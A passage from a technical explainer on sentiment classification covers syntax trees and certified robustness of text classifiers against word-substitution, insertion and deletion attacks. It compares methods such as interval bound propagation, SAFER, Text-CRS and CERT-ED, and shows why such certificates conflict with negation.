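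Other comparisons require knowledge of the world. One reviewer wrote, "Adam Sandler is to Gary Cooper what a gnat is to a racehorse." Swapping "gnat" and "racehorse" would turn the insult to Sandler into extravagant praise while leaving the tree unchanged. To understand either version, a reader needs to know that a racehorse is more impressive than a gnat.

### Where explicit structure is useful

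The best argument for a tree-based classifier is that a developer can inspect it. If the tensor network labels "not very good" positive, the developer can check the label at each node of the tree. If the tree itself is wrong, the parser is the likely cause. If the tree is right and "very good" has the correct label, the error arose when the network combined "not" with "very good". An ordinary transformer gives only a final label, so finding the cause takes the kind of internal experiments that researchers have run on large language models.

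Explicit rules can also work without labelled reviews. The pipeline that scored 79.0% on Spanish hotel reviews had no sentiment training, whereas the transformer that beat it had learned from 1,252 labelled reviews. Such rules could be a reasonable start for a company with no labelled data, but it should check them on its own texts first, because the same pipeline labelled only 32.7% of English news texts correctly, slightly worse than guessing among three labels.

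Evidence is mixed on whether grammatical structure reduces the need for training data. Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez saw their largest gains on small datasets, but joint training on negation helped Barnes and colleagues only when they had at least about 5,000 sentiment examples. The two experiments used different networks and different kinds of grammatical information, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

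A developer can test whether grammar helps by training three versions of the same transformer: one with no parses, one with correct parses, and one with parses from unrelated sentences of the same length. Each version needs several runs from different random starting points, and tests on both negation pairs and ordinary reviews. If the mismatched parses help as much as the correct ones, the improvement comes from the extra training task, not from grammar.

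## What a robustness guarantee covers

Tests and attacks include a limited number of edits, so a classifier that survives them may still fail on an untried edit. A robustness certificate is a proof that no edit in a stated set changes the prediction. Most published certificates apply only to swaps between similar words, so they don't cover adding "not".

### A proof for two words

Suppose a classifier adds up word scores and labels a text positive when the total is above zero. In "good film", an attacker may replace "good" with "decent" or "fine", and "film" with "movie" or "flick".

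| First word | Score | Second word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | +2.0 | film | 0 |
| decent | +0.8 | movie | +0.1 |
| fine | +0.5 | flick | −0.3 |

The lowest possible total is 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2, for "fine flick", and the highest is 2.0 + 0.1 = +2.1, for "good movie". All nine combinations have totals in this range, so the classifier labels every one positive.

Nine phrases are easy to check one by one, but a typical review has far too many versions for that. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues found that their lists of similar words allowed a median of 10³¹ versions per IMDb review. Adding up the lowest scores takes one step per word, however many combinations there are.

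The certificate for "good film" covers only the nine two-word phrases, so it doesn't cover "not good film". The proof would still be correct if the classifier got that longer phrase wrong.

### Interval bounds in a neural network

Jia and colleagues extended this calculation to neural networks with a method called interval bound propagation. For each number in a word's vector, the method records the lowest and highest values among the allowed words. It then calculates a range for each layer's outputs from the ranges of the layer before. If the final range lies entirely on the positive side, no allowed combination of swaps can make the prediction negative.

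The ranges can be much wider than necessary because the method doesn't track how the numbers are related. Suppose two parts of a network both hold the total for "good film", which lies between 0.2 and 2.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always zero, but the interval calculation gives a range from −1.9 to +1.9. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that a damaging edit exists.

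To narrow the intervals, Jia and colleagues trained their networks on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the worst loss that the intervals allow. The table shows results for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDb reviews. Certified accuracy is the share of reviews that the network labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

| Training | Accuracy after a search for damaging swaps | Certified accuracy |
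|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly swapped words | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Against the worst case | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The share of reviews whose predictions would stay correct under every allowed swap lies between the figures in the two columns, because the search can miss damaging edits and the proof can fail to verify predictions that are robust. For the network trained against the worst case, the two figures differ by less than one percentage point. That training lowered accuracy on unedited reviews from 89% to 81%.

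*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that loose ranges grow exponentially with network depth and become useless for BERT.

### Voting on random versions

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids this problem by treating the classifier as a black box. It makes many copies of a review, randomly replaces words in each with similar ones, and takes a vote on the label. Changing a word in the original only slightly changes which copies the method is likely to produce, so the vote can't shift far.

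For each word, the method has a set of possible replacements. If an attacker swaps the word for a synonym, the synonym's replacement set will overlap heavily with the original's. Let *q*ᵢ be the smallest overlap for word *i*, as a share of the set. If the attacker can change every word, no label's share of the vote can move by more than

*Q* = 1 − *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

The certificate holds if the winning label leads by more than 2*Q*. In an invented two-word example with overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90, *Q* is 1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 0.145, so the lead must exceed 0.29. A vote of 70% to 30% is enough, but 60% to 40% isn't. The method estimates the vote from a sample of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the developer chooses in advance.

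With BERT, the method reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDb. Larger replacement sets make the vote more stable but also change more of the meaning. For a convolutional network, certified accuracy rose from 65.6% with 20 replacements per word to 81.2% with 100, then fell to 65.1% with 1,000. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so it doesn't cover a company that runs the underlying classifier once per review.

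### Two recent claims of certified accuracy

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, train a network to have a small "growth bound matrix". Each entry *M*ᵢⱼ is the fastest rate at which output *i* can change with input number *j*. If each input number changes by δⱼ, then

change in output *i* ≤ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ|δⱼ|

The paper applies the method to convolutional networks, LSTMs, BERT and a newer sequence model called S4, using IMDb and Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions sorted by topic. It reports 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDb, but its results table shows that this is the accuracy after one attack. The paper doesn't report the share of reviews for which the bound proves that the label stays the same.

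*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) also limits how quickly those rates change in convolutional networks and bidirectional LSTMs. Its formula adds a second term to the limit above. The original limit already holds without this term, so adding it can't make the guarantee tighter, and any benefit must come from its effect on training.

The S-GBT paper also reports accuracy under attack as certified accuracy, counting only texts the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The 2025 figures appear to count all sampled texts. Multiplying the S-GBT figures by the classifier's ordinary accuracy gives a fairer comparison. These are the percentages for IMDb under three synonym attacks.

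| Classifier and attack | Growth bound matrix | S-GBT, published | S-GBT, estimated for all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, PWWS | 76.3 | 80.3 | 64 |
| Convolutional, GeneticAttack | 76.6 | 83.0 | 66 |
| Convolutional, PSO | 84.3 | 92.3 | 73 |
| LSTM, PWWS | 76.8 | 86.1 | 76 |
| LSTM, GeneticAttack | 77.8 | 85.6 | 76 |
| LSTM, PSO | 84.3 | 92.4 | 82 |

On this estimate, the newer method scores lower than the older one in every row. The same correction reduces its best result on Yahoo! Answers from 90.7% to about 57%, compared with 67.3% for the older method. Both methods cover only substitutions that keep the number of words the same, and both papers leave deletion to future work.

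### Insertions, deletions and changes of order

A certificate for word swaps gives no protection against inserted text, as Shao and colleagues showed when their added phrases fooled a certified network.

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses separate voting methods for four kinds of edit. Each certificate covers edits up to a maximum total size, called its radius. The paper reports certified accuracies for BERT on 500 IMDb reviews.

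| Edit | Weak noise | Strong noise | What the radius limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym swaps | 89.6% | 78.8% | how far down the synonym lists the replacements are |
| Reordering | 92.2% | 91.8% | the total number of places that words move |
| Insertion | 90.8% | 84.0% | the distance between word vectors, and the places moved |
| Deletion | 91.4% | 89.2% | the number of words deleted, and the places moved |

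The percentages are given without a radius, and Zhang and colleagues found that certified accuracy falls as the radius grows. The 90.8% figure therefore doesn't mean that an attacker can insert any word into nine out of ten reviews without changing the label.

The high score for reordering also suggests only that word order matters little for labelling long film reviews. With strong noise, the classifier votes on copies in which all the words are shuffled, which removes most of the information about what "not" applies to. The score is therefore little evidence that the classifier can interpret word order.

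In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) give a simpler guarantee. Its radius is a number of edits, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces any one word. They also show that Text-CRS can't guarantee resistance to even one arbitrary insertion or deletion in texts longer than two words. For example, if a review fills a classifier's limit of 100 words, Text-CRS treats deleting the first word as moving a blank 99 places to the end and moving the other 99 words one place each. These moves total 198 places, but the reordering radius of Text-CRS can never exceed 100.

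CERT-ED adapts a method from *RS-Del* (2023). It makes copies of a review, deletes each word with probability *p*, and takes a vote. An edit has no effect on copies from which the edited word is missing. If the winning label has a share μ of the vote, its share after *r* edits is at least

μ − 1 + *p*ʳ

With two labels, the certificate holds as long as this lower bound is at least one half. If *p* = 0.9 and μ = 0.8, the bound is 0.8 − 1 + 0.729 = 0.529 after three edits and 0.456 after four, so the radius is three.

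On IMDb, Huang and colleagues found that a larger radius costs accuracy on unedited reviews. The ordinary classifier scored 93.5%.

| Words deleted from each copy | Accuracy on unedited reviews | Median radius |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93.2% | 1 |
| 90% | 88.3% | 2 |
| 95% | 85.6% | 3 |
| 99% | 68.0% | 6 |

With 90% deletion, "not" and "good" both survive in only 1% of copies (0.1 × 0.1), so the vote depends almost entirely on copies missing one or both words. This is a poor way to classify "not a good film". Huang and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell most on IMDb because a single word such as "not" can matter there. *AdaptDel* (2025) extends this kind of certificate to adaptable deletion rates.

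### When the certified set contains a negation

A certificate that covers any one-word insertion seems to solve the problem of negation, but for short texts it makes an error certain:

1. A certificate for "The film is good" covers every text within one edit, so the classifier gives them all the same label.
2. "The film is not good" is one edit away.
3. The two sentences have opposite true labels.
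4. The classifier must therefore be wrong about one of them.

A robustness certificate proves that a classifier gives a text and its permitted edits the same label. The proof can be valid even when this requirement is wrong, as it is when an edit reverses the text's meaning. A classifier with such a certificate for every pair of opposite-meaning texts in a contrast set would mislabel at least one text in each pair, so its consistency, the share of pairs with both texts labelled correctly, would be zero. This problem is less common with full reviews, where adding one "not" rarely reverses the true label.

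A reordering certificate has the same problem. Moving two words one place each turns the complaint "It's just not acceptable" into the praise "It's not just acceptable", so any certificate with a radius above two covers both.

Even swapping a word for a listed synonym can change a sentence's sentiment when the word is near a negator. Zhang and colleagues give "excellent" as a synonym for "good". That swap preserves the sentiment of "The film is good" but can turn the complaint "The film is not good" into mild praise.

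A sound certificate must leave out every edit that changes the true label, so whoever defines the allowed edits has to know which ones do. Jia and colleagues and Ye and colleagues rule out some of these edits by choosing similar words from vectors that other researchers had adjusted to keep antonyms apart. This doesn't guarantee that a swap preserves meaning. Jia and colleagues allowed swaps such as "bad" to "wicked" and "incredible" to "unthinkable". They also considered treating all neighbouring words as identical, which would have made a classifier automatically robust to the swaps. But following the links from neighbour to neighbour put 19,122 of their 50,000 words in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

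Chen and colleagues blame missed antonyms on a mismatch between distance and meaning. Because of the same mismatch, no single certificate radius can include all the harmless edits and exclude all the harmful ones.

### Certifying that the label changes

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) describes verification as checking a classifier against a specification. The specification usually requires the prediction to stay the same, but a developer could instead require it to change for a listed set of negations.

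To label all nine phrases negative after "not" is added, the small classifier must bring even the highest total, +2.1, below zero. Giving "not" a weight of −2.2 would do this, but it would also make "not bad film" negative. If "not" instead reversed the sign of the total, the nine negated phrases would score between −2.1 and −0.2. That would certify all of them as negative and still allow "not bad film" to be positive.

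For a real classifier, a developer could certify the original and negated sentences separately, requiring "positive" around one and "negative" around the other. Interval bounds and random word swaps can both do this, since each sentence keeps its own length. The developer would need to:

- list the negations to cover, such as "is not" and "fails to", and specify where each may occur
- have people confirm the true label of each negated sentence
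- make a separate list of safe swaps for it, leaving out "excellent" as a replacement for "good" after "not"
- train the classifier against the worst case for both sentences

An edit-distance certificate can't work here. If two sentences are one edit apart and need different labels, neither can have a radius of one.

For a short list of complete sentences, running a deterministic classifier on each one is enough to prove what it does on that list. Interval bounds become useful when each negated sentence also has millions of allowed word swaps. Either way, the guarantee covers only the listed sentences and their allowed swaps, so a classifier certified on "is not" and "fails to" could still get "hardly" wrong.
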